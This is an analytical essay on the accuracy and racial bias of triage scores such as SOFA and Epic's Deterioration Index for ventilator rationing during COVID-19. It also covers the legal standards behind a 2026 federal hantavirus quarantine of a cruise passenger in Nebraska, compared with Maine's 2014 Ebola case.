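Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on the patients for whom a ventilator shortage would have mattered most. Their 2021 *JAMA* study covered 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia whom doctors put on ventilators in 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States between March and August 2020. About 60% died or went into hospice care. According to Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021), the area under the curve was 0.59 for SOFA and 0.66 for age alone. The NHS app's developers reported 0.85 on the same measure.

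In 100 random pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the SOFA score would identify the survivor 59 times, age 66 times and a coin toss 50 times.

Suppose 100 of these patients need ventilators, the hospital has 50, and 40 of the 100 would survive with one. If the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows.

| How the hospital chooses | Area under the curve | Survivors among the 50 treated | Patients refused who would have lived |
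|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| SOFA | 0.59 | 23 | 17 |
| Age alone | 0.66 | 25 | 15 |
| Perfect prediction | 1.00 | 40 | 0 |

Triage by SOFA score saves three more people than a lottery does, but the hospital still turns away 17 patients it could have saved and gives ventilators to 27 who die anyway.

SOFA probably performed poorly mainly because it works best when several organs are failing, and patients who need a ventilator for COVID-19 usually have one failing organ system, the lungs. Among Raschke's patients, 83.5% had a lung score of 3 or 4, and 95% had almost no trouble with blood pressure. Half the patients therefore had totals between 4 and 8, which makes them hard to rank. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* adds that only three of the six organ scores are associated with death from COVID-19.

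A smaller study, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, found the opposite, reporting an area under the curve of 0.88 among 320 patients with severe breathing trouble at Henry Ford Hospital. But only 111 of them were on ventilators, and deaths are easier to predict in a group that includes much less ill people. A hospital that is rationing ventilators has to choose among people who all need one, so Raschke's result is the better guide to triage.

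Replacing SOFA with another score might not have helped much. NEJM Journal Watch describes a test of 32 published scores, 23 of them developed for COVID-19, on 14,343 patients at 39 university hospitals in and around Paris. None of the scores predicted death with high accuracy.

### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. The first has a SOFA score of 6, with four points for the lungs, one for blood pressure and one for consciousness. The second has a score of 9, with four points for the lungs, one for blood pressure and four for the kidneys. New York's plan puts the first patient in the red group and the second in the yellow, so the first gets the ventilator.

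The score was wrong about the second patient, who would have lived. They had been on dialysis for years, so their four kidney points reflected a stable condition rather than new kidney failure. Without those points, the two patients would have been in the same group and the hospital would have drawn lots between them. The National Academy of Medicine criticises SOFA because creatinine levels cannot be used to distinguish long-standing kidney disease from new kidney disease.

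Whether the mistake cost a life depends on the first patient. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, studied 3,707 admissions in which patients at hospitals around Rochester, New York, received ventilators. Of those with a SOFA score of 1 to 7, 76% survived, compared with 56% of those with 8 to 11. If the two patients have these chances and their outcomes are independent, 100 such pairs divide up like this:

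| What would happen with treatment | Pairs out of 100 | Lives saved by treating the first patient | Lives saved by treating the second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would live | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Only the first would live | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Only the second would live | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Neither would live | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100 | 76 | 56 |

The hospital does best by following the score, which saves 76 lives, compared with 66 for a coin toss. Even so, 56 of the 100 patients it refuses would have lived with a ventilator. In 13 of these 56 cases, the patient chosen instead died, so a better prediction would have saved a life. In the other 43, both patients would have lived with a ventilator, so one would have died whichever the hospital chose.

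A health authority that is unsure whether a contact is infected can offer daily tests instead of quarantine, as the English trials showed. No such option exists for a patient who needs a ventilator, because the only way to find out whether treatment will work is to give it. Better prediction would not make up for a shortage of ventilators either. About 73% of all the Rochester patients survived, so with 50 ventilators for every 100 patients, at least 23 who could have lived would have died under any allocation rule.

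Someone wrongly confined for 14 days turns out to be healthy, but refusing treatment hides the error, because a patient wrongly refused a ventilator usually dies, as the score predicted. The Academy suspects that this distorted the early COVID-19 data, since some older patients may have died because doctors withheld treatment. Studies of triage scores avoid the problem by including only patients who received ventilators and checking whom the score would have refused.

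These deaths can be prevented only by avoiding the shortage, so transferring patients to hospitals with available ventilators is the counterpart of the least restrictive alternative in quarantine law. The Academy found that some places declared a crisis before making full use of transfers, and that some hospitals refused patients because of their insurance.

### Errors that differ by race

A score can rank patients fairly well overall and still be wrong about a whole group. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, examined 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black. Both SOFA and LAPS2, a more detailed score that uses laboratory results, overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. LAPS2 had this bias even though it ranked patients more accurately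 by risk of death, ordering 76 pairs in 100 correctly compared with 68 for SOFA.

Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, written by Ashana, reports that, in a simulation using a popular set of tiers, SOFA would have wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top tier. Those patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower tiers. Ashana calls the simulation rudimentary.

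Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern. Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, but in the top priority tier of Pennsylvania's system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. To estimate how many Black patients the system misplaced, they raised the cut-offs for Black patients until the two groups' death rates matched, which took two points. Depending on the severity of the shortage, the share of Black patients wrongly denied care would range from 2.3%, if only the bottom tier went without care, to 15.6%, if only the top tier received it.

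Creatinine probably explains part of the gap, since Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients with the same kidney function. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error in Ashana's data. But Miller and colleagues found that a smaller difference remained after adjusting for age, other illnesses and the reason for admission, and they could not establish its cause.

Evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that when staff scored 498 intensive-care patients during a COVID-19 surge, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be placed in the lowest-priority group. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, a study of 1,127 patients at two hospitals, found no significant link between race and priority.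 Miller and colleagues object that equal priority does not prove a score fair, because if Black patients are more likely to survive than their scores suggest, they should have higher priority than white patients with the same scores.

New York's triage tiers gave Black patients in Rochester a ventilator 50.4% of the time and white patients 50.0%, and age-adjusted survival did not differ significantly by race. The error in triage scores is therefore well documented for intensive-care patients in general, but less certain for patients who needed ventilators because of COVID-19.

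The simplest remedy is to change the measurement. Colorado replaced its SOFA score with a modified one in 2021 to reduce the bias attributed to creatinine. Separate cut-offs for Black patients would correct the error more directly, but they would make race a factor in deciding who gets a ventilator. The Academy notes that using race to allocate medical resources raises legal objections about equal protection.

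### Models that learn from patient records

Hospitals already use machine learning to predict which patients will get worse. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an emergency transfer to intensive care. At least 100 American hospital systems use it, and it produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*.

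The index is meant to get patients more care, so a false alarm normally leads only to an extra doctor's visit. If a hospital used the same number to decide who should go without a ventilator, a patient could die because of a false alarm.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the index in 2021 on 392 COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan, about 26% of whom deteriorated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.79. At a cut-off of 69, the index flagged 39% of the patients who deteriorated, and 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated. For every 100 patients, it would correctly flag 10, wrongly flag about four and miss 16. These figures imply that the index did not flag about 95% of the stable patients, but the review lists 80%, which is inconsistent with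 its other figures.

Singh's 0.79 is not directly comparable with Raschke's 0.59 for SOFA, because Singh's patients ranged from mildly to severely ill. Patel and colleagues consider Singh's study at high risk of bias because it included only COVID-19 patients. That objection is fair when the result is applied to ordinary wards, but not to a COVID-19 surge.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models covering over 2.3 million patients. The next table gives the errors in both directions for some of them.

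| Model and setting | Cut-off | Missed, out of 100 true cases | Wrong, out of 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index, COVID-19 patients, Michigan | 69 | 61 | 26 |
| Deterioration Index, seven hospitals, Yale New Haven | 41 | 50 | 94 |
| Deterioration Index, seven hospitals, Yale New Haven | 54 | 76 | 86 |
| Sepsis Model, Michigan | 6 | 67 | 88 |

At Yale New Haven, a higher cut-off for the index reduced false alarms but missed more patients who deteriorated. The index raised many more false alarms there than among Singh's patients, mostly because few ordinary patients deteriorate. Its pooled area under the curve across studies was 0.79, but it was 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients. For its sepsis model, Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, while independent studies averaged 0.65.

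Even Epic's best result would not justify refusing care. Its model for deaths in intensive care reached an AUC of 0.89 in a study of 63,775 Mayo Clinic patients, of whom 3.5% died. If the scores again follow bell curves, a cut-off that caught half the deaths would flag, for every 1,000 patients, about 17 who would die and about 40 who would live.

The index seems to predict death less well when all the patients are very ill. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (2025) reports an average index of 62.6 among patients who died within 48 hours and 53.5 among those who did not. The scores varied so much within each group that, if they follow bell curves, a patient who died would have a higher index than one who did not in only about 65 of 100 such pairs.

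None of the eight allocation rules that Walsh and colleagues simulated for their 2026 study uses machine learning or a language model. To apply rules about chronic illness, the researchers searched diagnosis codes and then read charts by hand. A language model might do this slow work in seconds.

A model that reads clinical notes for triage could hurt patients by recording a severe illness they don't have or by missing one they do. Under the Pittsburgh plan, a patient with a SOFA score of 4 normally gets one priority point, and patients with fewer points go first. If the model misread a note ruling out incurable cancer as a diagnosis of it, the patient would have five points and rank behind everyone without a severe chronic illness. If it missed a real diagnosis, someone unlikely to survive the year might go to the front of the queue. A hospital would need to measure both error rates on its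 own notes, because overall accuracy can hide these errors when so few patients have such illnesses.

### Scores against lotteries

Supporters of scores have good arguments that do not depend on accuracy. Walsh and colleagues (2023) list consistency, transparency and accountability, and add that a score may spare doctors some of the guilt of choosing. A score also leaves less room for a doctor's prejudice about, say, a disabled patient. Scores are easier to correct, too. Ashana and Miller could find the racial error in SOFA because anyone can recalculate the score from old records, which is impossible with a doctor's unrecorded judgement.

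The Academy replies that no widely available tool is reliable enough to exclude an individual from critical care. It recommends using scores as part of an individual assessment, with quick access to expert advice, and developing better scores with machine learning. But expert review takes time, and in the New York simulation the hospitals had to withdraw or withhold as many as 29 ventilators in a single day.

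A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, and nobody has to judge whose life is more likely to be saved. First come, first served is also simple, but it favours people who live near a hospital, have transport and trust doctors. Herington and colleagues estimated how many additional deaths a lottery would cause if there were one bed for every two patients.

| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients | More than a lottery |
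|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | – |
| Maryland (SOFA and severe illness) | 371 | 8 |
| New York (SOFA tiers) | 376 | 13 |
| SOFA without tiers | 380 | 17 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 389 | 26 |
| Age bands | 392 | 29 |

New York's plan does little better than a lottery because it usually relies on one. In Rochester, 86% of patients were in its top tier, so in about three quarters of random pairs both patients would have had the same priority and the hospital would have drawn lots. Choosing within each pair with advance knowledge of who would live could have saved about 100 more people per 1,000 than a lottery. New York's tiers achieve about an eighth of that gain.

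Anyone who thinks equal chances matter could reasonably give up 13 lives in 1,000 for them, though I think most people would find 29 harder to accept. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives patients with better prospects better odds. If the odds for the two patients above were proportional to their chances of survival, the lottery would save about 68 lives per 100 pairs, only two more than a coin toss and eight fewer than always following the score.

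Age does best in the table but is the hardest measure to defend. The Academy recommends that triage exclude it, and American civil rights officials restricted its use during the pandemic. Using age also changes who benefits, because White patients in Rochester were older on average. Age bands saved only 4 more of them per 1,000 than a lottery, while New York's tiers saved 13 or 14 more. Leaving age out may still be right, but in this simulation New York's tiers, which ignore age, saved about 16 fewer lives per 1,000 than age bands.

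### Reassessing patients on ventilators

Most crisis plans reassess patients in some way after treatment begins. A patient's response to several days of treatment should reveal more than a score taken beforehand. Herington and colleagues left reassessment out of their simulation, so their table may underrate the plans that use it.

Walsh and colleagues (2023) applied New York's plan to 674 patients who had received ventilators at a New York City hospital system in the spring of 2020. In the simulation, the shortage lasted 15 days, and about 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost one. Nearly 95% of those patients lost a ventilator they were already using.

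The plan often gave ventilators to the wrong patients. Of the patients it refused or removed, 44.4% actually survived, compared with only about 35% of those who received the freed ventilators. On average, it reallocated 154 ventilators, which would have caused about 71 deaths and prevented about 53. The difference in survival rates could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but there was no sign of the gain in survival that would justify taking a ventilator away from someone.

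The problem was mostly timing. The plan expected steady improvement within the first week, but half the patients needed a ventilator for 12 days or longer. Many of the patients who lost their ventilators had been on them for at least seven days with a moderate or low score that was not improving. About 61% of these patients survived. The plan put them in the same blue group as people with severe organ failure and drew lots among them.

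Missing data caused mistakes in the other direction. Nearly a third of the patients in the red group at intubation lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Since missing scores counted as zero, these patients looked healthy, but only 20% of them survived.

Walsh and colleagues then divided the blue group by current SOFA score, so that the sickest would lose their ventilators first. This version took ventilators from more people, about 188, but only 25% of them would have survived if they had kept them. Avoidable deaths among people who lost ventilators therefore fell from 73 to about 47. But the researchers tested the change on the same patients whose results had suggested it, so it may work less well elsewhere. Their 2026 study sets up a comparison of eight rules, including a lottery and first come, first served, but they have not yet published the survival results.

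The Academy recommends a stricter standard for removing a ventilator than for choosing between two waiting patients. A slightly better chance of survival may be enough to decide who gets an available ventilator. Before a ventilator is taken from one patient for another, more than one expert should agree that the difference in their chances is large, and the first patient should have had enough time on it to show whether it was helping. For many COVID-19 patients in New York, that would have meant waiting well beyond the first week.

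## The 2026 hantavirus quarantine in Nebraska

The longer an exposed person stays well in quarantine, the less likely it is that they were infected. In June 2026 the US government kept Angela Perryman, a cruise ship passenger with no symptoms, in a federal unit in Omaha, Nebraska, for the last week of a 42-day quarantine, against the advice of its own medical reviewer. No software had flagged her, and officials made every decision themselves, but her case still shows what American law requires of the evidence behind a quarantine, whether a person or a program raised the suspicion.

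### Eighteen passengers

The first passenger on the MV Hondius fell ill on 3 April, around the time the ship left Argentina, but no laboratory identified the cause, a South American hantavirus called Andes virus, until 5 May. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodent droppings and urine. Andes virus is the only one known to spread between people, mostly through close, prolonged contact with someone who already has symptoms. About 40% of people who develop its lung disease die, and no vaccine or specific treatment exists. By 2 July WHO (2026) had counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the ship.

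*Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel* (Naqvi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, describes what happened to the 28 Americans on the cruise. Ten had left before anyone recognised the outbreak. The government flew the other 18 home from Tenerife, and they landed on 11 May. Sixteen went to Omaha, where one entered a treatment centre because of an unclear swab result. The other two, who were travelling together, went to a treatment centre in Georgia because one had symptoms. Blood tests on all 18 were negative, and by 15 May they were all in the National Quarantine Unit in Omaha.

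None of the 18 developed hantavirus disease. Neither did any of the other 70 US residents under monitoring, most of whom had shared a flight with a sick passenger. The 18 were therefore false positives, people who had been exposed but not infected.

The CDC treated everyone who had been on the ship since 3 April as a high-risk contact, regardless of how much contact they had had with sick passengers. Perryman recalled only passing contact with one passenger who fell ill. Like Chengdu's 800-metre squares, this was a fixed rule based on location, but it was far better targeted. *Rapid Scientific Advice on the management of passengers* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, listed eight cases by 9 May, equal to about 5% of the 147 people aboard when the alarm was raised. In Chengdu, cases made up 0.006% of the people flagged.

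### From a voluntary stay to an order

Perryman, 47, was a retired emergency planner who had spent eight years of her career in Iraq. She lived mostly in Ecuador and kept a home with friends in Florida. Federal officials publicly described the stay in Omaha as voluntary and were careful to avoid the word "quarantine", according to NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine*. Perryman said she agreed to stay until 22 May after a CDC official and the unit's medical director urged her to do so to protect the public.

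The other passenger who wanted to leave was a 30-year-old man from New York State. According to his account in Inside Medicine's *Andes hantavirus*, officials warned the group in a video call on 17 May that anyone who did not agree to stay until 31 May would receive a formal order. He and Perryman refused. On 18 May each received an order from Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's acting director, and a warning that violating it could bring a fine and up to a year in jail. It was the first time the federal government had ordered anyone into quarantine since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second in about half a century.

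The other 16 passengers stayed without an order, though this was arguably not a free choice, since officials had shown what they would do to anyone who declined. The federal rules in eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine* require the government to serve a written order within 72 hours of taking someone into custody and reassess it within another 72 hours. Only then can the person ask for a medical review. This process did not start while the stay was officially voluntary. The man from New York accused officials of being deliberately vague about his status to avoid the deadline.

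### What the government had to show

The CDC may quarantine people whom it "reasonably" believes to be infected, but the rules define this broadly. The order must set out "specific articulable facts" from which an official could infer that the person has been exposed and "is or may be" carrying the infection. If the person has no symptoms, the disease must also be one that would probably cause a public health emergency if it spread. Such emergencies include any outbreak that is very likely to kill people if uncontrolled.

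These requirements would apply equally to a suspicion that came from software. The Israeli text messages would not have met them, because they gave the date of a contact but none of the evidence for it. A match between two phones might meet them if the order explained where and when the match occurred and how an official had ruled out a wall between the two people. A risk score that no official could explain probably would not meet them on its own.

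Perryman's exposure was much easier to establish, since she had spent weeks on a ship with people who had Andes virus. The government's authority had one possible gap, because federal quarantine covers only diseases the president has listed by executive order. The physician Céline Gounder, in *The Quarantine Powers We Gutted After COVID*, pointed out that the list does not name hantavirus and concluded that the CDC could not compel anyone. The CDC presumably relied on the listed category of viral haemorrhagic fevers, which some hantaviruses cause.

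The rules set no minimum probability of infection. The phrase "may be" covers a chance of one in two or one in ten thousand, and it applies until the last day on which the person could reasonably be expected to become infectious. The CDC took that to be day 42 for Andes virus.

### How the chance of infection falls

Suppose that the chance of infection when a person leaves the ship is p, and that a share F(t) of infected people have developed symptoms by day t. For someone who is still well on day t, the chance of infection is

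p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)).

The top of the fraction is the chance of being infected but not yet ill, and the bottom is the chance of being well for any reason. If 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of infection, about 50 are infected and 950 are not. By the day when 95% of infected people have fallen ill, 47.5 of the 50 have symptoms and are in hospital. That leaves 2.5 infected people among the 952.5 who are still well, or 0.26%.

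A starting value of 5% is reasonable for the Hondius. It matches the share of people aboard who were known cases by 9 May, and the worldwide case count rose by only five after that date, equal to 3.4% of the 147 people aboard. If anything, 5% is slightly too high for Perryman.

The values of F(t) have to come from small studies. Vial, Valdivieso and colleagues (2006), in *Incubation Period of Hantavirus Cardiopulmonary Syndrome*, studied 20 patients in Chile who caught Andes virus on a visit to an area with infected rodents, so their dates of exposure were clear. They fell ill 7 to 39 days after exposure, with a median of 18 days. For the 11 exposed for less than 48 hours, whose timing is more precise, the range was 14 to 32 days and the median was also 18. *Person-to-Person Transmission of Andes Virus (ANDV)*, a 2026 systematic review of 33 studies, gives a median of 20.8 days.

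The next table shows two curves based on these figures, assuming that the logarithm of the incubation period follows a bell curve. The quick curve uses the median and spread of the 11 briefly exposed patients. The slow curve uses the review's longer median and the wider spread of all 20 patients. Day 0 is 10 May, when the passengers left the ship.

| Day | Date | What happened | Chance of infection, quick curve | Chance of infection, slow curve |
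|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 May | First order | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 21 | 31 May | First order due to end | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 32 | 11 June | Reviewer recommends release | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 36 | 15 June | Kennedy's order | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 42 | 21 June | Quarantine ends | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The true figures probably lie between the columns. A sample of eleven patients is too small to rule out that as many as a quarter of infected people take longer than 32 days to fall ill, so the quick curve may be too optimistic. The slow curve is too pessimistic at the end, because it implies that about 6% of infected people fall ill after day 42, the longest incubation period the CDC recognises.

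On either curve the chance barely changed in the first week, so the date of the first order matters. On 18 May, Perryman's good health was almost no evidence that she was uninfected, since very few infected people would have fallen ill by then. Her negative blood tests did not rule out infection either, because they could not detect a virus that was still incubating.

Naqvi and colleagues note that the virus can appear in the blood before symptoms do, so a run of later negative tests would have lowered the chance faster than the table shows. But the government lost some of the evidence it needed because it had misled Perryman about the stay. She declined a second round of tests in May because she no longer trusted officials to use the results responsibly.

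### The review and Kennedy's order

From 31 May the government let passengers finish the 42 days at home if their state agreed to its conditions. These were daily in-person visits and round-the-clock surveillance by police or public officials, according to *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* (Swenson and Stobbe, 2026). Twelve of the 18 eventually went home this way. Florida refused the conditions and instead offered a daily temperature and symptom check by video or phone, so the CDC extended Perryman's order to 21 June. She had already paid $4,000 to rent a house in Florida where she could be alone.

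She asked for a medical review. Michael Bell, a CDC doctor who had not been involved in the order, heard evidence from two senior colleagues and an outside expert. The experts agreed that Florida's plan was reasonable. In a nine-page report on 11 June, Bell recommended that the CDC let her go home if Florida took responsibility for monitoring her and had a hospital ready. He wrote that the CDC's measures were "not the least restrictive available".

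The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made the final decision. The rules bar the official who issued an order from deciding on the reviewer's report, which may be why Bhattacharya did not. On 15 June Kennedy ordered that Perryman stay in quarantine, and she received a copy of the order under her door. McPhillips reports in *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine* that Kennedy wrote that "the requirements for Federal quarantine continue to be met" and did not address any of the details in Bell's report.

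Bell and Kennedy were largely answering different questions. Perryman might still have been infected, by the rules' loose standard, even though home monitoring would have been enough. The reviewer must determine whether a less restrictive alternative would protect the public, but the rules do not expressly require the official who reads the report to adopt that alternative. In *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), which introduced the current rules, CDC promised only to "seek to use the least restrictive means necessary". A person whose order continues after a review can request another review only based on significant new facts.

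Perryman's quarantine ended with everyone else's on 21 June. She had spent 42 days in the unit, about five weeks of them under a federal order. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kennedy orders woman to stay in hantavirus quarantine, despite CDC recommendation* (2026) reported that she could spend about an hour a day on the roof, where armed guards watched her.

### For and against the facility

The government had serious reasons for the quarantine in May. If each of the 18 had a 5% chance of infection, there was a 60% chance that at least one was infected. Andes virus can take a patient from fever to respiratory failure quickly, and the unit was next to a hospital that could treat it. Jake Rosmarin, another passenger, chose to stay all 42 days because doctors and tests were close by, according to ABC News' *Quarantine ends for all 18 Americans exposed to hantavirus on cruise ship* (2026). One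 sick passenger had already taken two commercial flights in April, and health authorities in several countries then had to find and monitor the people on board. None of the 18 fell ill, but this does not prove the precautions were pointless, since a 5% risk for each person would still leave a 40% chance that nobody was infected.

After 31 May, the government's argument mostly concerned Florida. Courtney Spencer, a spokeswoman for Kennedy's department, said that without proper monitoring by the state, the order was necessary for the well-being of Perryman and her community.

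The monitoring Florida offered was close to what the CDC had first recommended for high-risk contacts at home, a daily check by phone, text or email. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Health experts 'stunned' by Trump officials' strict quarantine measures* reports that the agency later tightened this to two in-person visits a day. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, objected that the visits exposed health workers to people who might be infected, when a video call would do. In 2018, a woman with Andes virus took two domestic flights while ill. Officials reached 51 of her 53 contacts and only advised them to take their own temperature for 42 days, and none of them fell ill.

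The government did not need Florida's agreement either. Federal rules allow "conditional release", in which a health official supervises an exposed person outside a facility. The official can do this by phone, video, text message or wearable tracker. The CDC could in principle have sent Perryman to her rented house and checked on her from Atlanta, using software as a less restrictive alternative to keeping her in a facility.

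Other authorities also accepted less strict quarantine. WHO advised that high-risk contacts quarantine in a designated facility or at home, according to BMJ Best Practice. Argentina, which has the most experience with the virus, had cut its quarantine for high-risk contacts from 40 days to 30, Science (2026) reported. Under that rule, Perryman would have been free on 9 June, two days before Bell finished his report.

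The critics' strongest example was seven Americans who had left the ship early. They were also high-risk contacts, but they spent their entire monitoring period in their home states. In mid-May the difference in treatment was partly defensible because their 42 days had started about two weeks earlier. On 18 May their chance of infection was perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with 5% for Perryman. By the end of the month she had reached the same point in her 42 days, but the government still would not let her complete her monitoring at home.

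No official has given a scientific reason for the conditions that kept her in Omaha. Bhattacharya told state officials in May that the decision to hold passengers had come from the highest levels of government, according to people familiar with the call. When the CDC closed its response on 24 June, a reporter asked twice for the scientific basis of round-the-clock monitoring. Brendan Jackson, who led the briefing, replied both times that the decision had been made across the federal government (CDC, 2026).

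Both men who signed Perryman's orders had been prominent opponents of COVID-19 restrictions. In the same weeks, the administration was closing the border to travellers from countries with Ebola, and critics suspect it wanted to look tough. The refusal to give reasons makes this suspicion hard to dismiss but does not prove it.

### Gostin's two verdicts

The law professor Lawrence Gostin, who helped shape the federal rules, told NPR in May that the evidence for the first order was "very strong". In June, after the facts had changed a good deal in four weeks, he called the last order "an egregious violation" of a citizen's rights.

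By 15 June, keeping Perryman in the Omaha unit had less benefit. Suppose home monitoring would fail to catch one infected person in ten before they exposed someone else. The chance that holding her would prevent an exposure was then about 1 in 200 on 18 May, and between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 50,000 on 15 June. The last order was less of a burden on her, since it covered 6 days instead of 13, but the benefit had fallen by a factor of 8 to 250.

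The option of home quarantine had also become firmer. In May, when Gostin said that she needed to be separated from the population "for a period of time", she had only her own plan for doing this in Florida. By 15 June, a state health department had offered to monitor her, and the CDC's reviewer had found the department's plan adequate after hearing the CDC's own witnesses. In June, Gostin objected to where she was being quarantined, because he thought there was a broad medical consensus that she could finish her quarantine at home.

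James Hodge, a public health lawyer at Arizona State University, initially thought only that Perryman might have a good case, because the CDC had no direct evidence that she would break a home quarantine. The CDC's medical declaration supporting the order stated that infected people "are generally only infectious while symptomatic". That is a reason to monitor someone closely, but not obviously a reason to do it in Nebraska. The man from New York had an even stronger claim, because he planned to stay alone in his parents' guesthouse and said his county had already drafted a legal order to keep him there.

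### Maine, October 2014

Kaci Hickox, the nurse whom a Maine judge declined to quarantine, came home from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone in October 2014. New Jersey held her for about three days, much of it in a tent beside a hospital, although she tested negative. When she reached Maine, the state asked a court to keep her out of public places and at least three feet from other people until 10 November, 21 days after her last exposure.

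Maine's law required the state to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that its measures were necessary to protect others, a demanding standard but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. On 31 October, Judge Charles LaVerdiere ruled that the state had not met this standard, because Hickox had no symptoms and so could not yet infect anyone. He ordered her to accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with health officials and report any symptoms at once, but she did not become ill.

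The state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the restrictions on Hickox were needed, not that she was infected. Requiring proof of infection would make quarantine impossible, because nobody can show by that standard that a healthy person is carrying a virus. Restrictions can be justified for someone with a 5% chance of infection if nothing milder would work, but even a 50% chance can be insufficient if daily checks would work just as well.

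Kennedy's order would almost certainly have failed under Maine's rule, because the experts at the hearing had agreed that a milder measure was reasonable. The first order would have been a closer case, because Andes virus has a longer incubation period than Ebola and has been studied less. The CDC would still have had to explain why the unit was necessary when its own guidance allowed quarantine at home.

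The Maine court also acted faster, ruling within about a day of the state's request, with ten days of the quarantine left. When Kennedy made his decision, 15 days of the 21-day extension of Perryman's order had passed. The federal rules leave people free to go to court, but they set no deadline for the medical review beyond "as soon as practicable". Even people who win their review gain little if it takes up most of a short confinement.

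### State laws since COVID

Most quarantine power in the United States belongs to the states, and many have cut it back since 2020. Gounder reports that by September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority, and at least 16 of them had limited the power to order quarantine or isolation. A Stanford Law School analysis found that state legislatures adopted 191 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, and all but 17 added constraints.

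| State | Change, as Gounder describes it |
|---|---|
| Ohio | The legislature can cancel any health department order, and officials cannot reissue a similar one |
| Utah | The state health officer can no longer order quarantine or isolation |
| Arkansas | Officials need a medical diagnosis before they can order quarantine |
| Montana | In an emergency, officials cannot keep people from worship or private businesses unless they are confirmed cases under a quarantine order |

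The Maine law that protected Hickox let the state confine someone if it could prove the need, whereas Utah's law stops its health officer from issuing an order however good the evidence is. Arkansas's requirement comes close to abolishing quarantine, because quarantine is meant for people who have been exposed but not diagnosed.

Gounder worries about a disease more contagious than Andes virus, and about contacts who refuse to cooperate. Even in states that kept their powers, officials usually need a court hearing to enforce an order. That takes days, and the person can move about freely in the meantime. When she wrote, all the hantavirus contacts were still cooperating.

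The laws may also harm the people they are meant to protect. The New York man's county could offer him a legally binding home quarantine. A state whose officials cannot issue such an order can offer only a promise, which the federal government was not accepting in 2026. Florida's case was different as far as anyone knows, since the state rejected the surveillance as excessive and did not say it lacked the power. But a passenger from a state that could not order home quarantine could have ended up like Perryman, with no binding order available except one that kept them in Omaha.

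## How wrong decisions were found and corrected

The doctor who reviewed Angela Perryman's quarantine agreed with her, but she had to stay in Omaha because the health secretary made the final decision. Few people in the other cases got even that much review. The table compares what a person could do about a wrong decision in each case and who checked the system afterwards.

| Case | Who could appeal, and to whom | Time to an answer | Share who succeeded | Who audited the system |
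|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1900 | Residents, by suing in federal court | 17 days from the order | Everyone, once the judge ended the cordon | A federal commission, on the disease only |
| Moscow app, 2020 | Anyone fined, to the city or a court | Not published | 468 of about 54,000 fines (0.9%) in one batch, plus some single cases | None known |
| Israel, July–December 2020 | Anyone texted, to the Health Ministry | 24 hours by law, sometimes several days | 60% of appeals, 39.5% of texts | State Comptroller and Supreme Court |
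| Chengdu, 2021 | No appeal, but two negative tests released a person | About three days | Almost everyone | None known |
| Zhengzhou, 2022 | No known procedure; depositors complained online | Until the press took up the story | Not published | The city's party discipline commission |
| NHS app | Nobody needed to, since alerts were advice | – | – | University researchers and the Covid-19 Inquiry |
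| New York's ventilator plan (simulated) | Staff rescored patients already on a ventilator | Two days at the earliest | – | University researchers |
| Nebraska, 2026 | The person confined, to a CDC reviewer and then the health secretary | 15 days into a 21-day extension | Reviewer agreed, secretary refused | None known |

The success rates are weak evidence of which system was more accurate, because a city that cancels under 1% of its fines may have an accurate app or an office that dismisses valid complaints.

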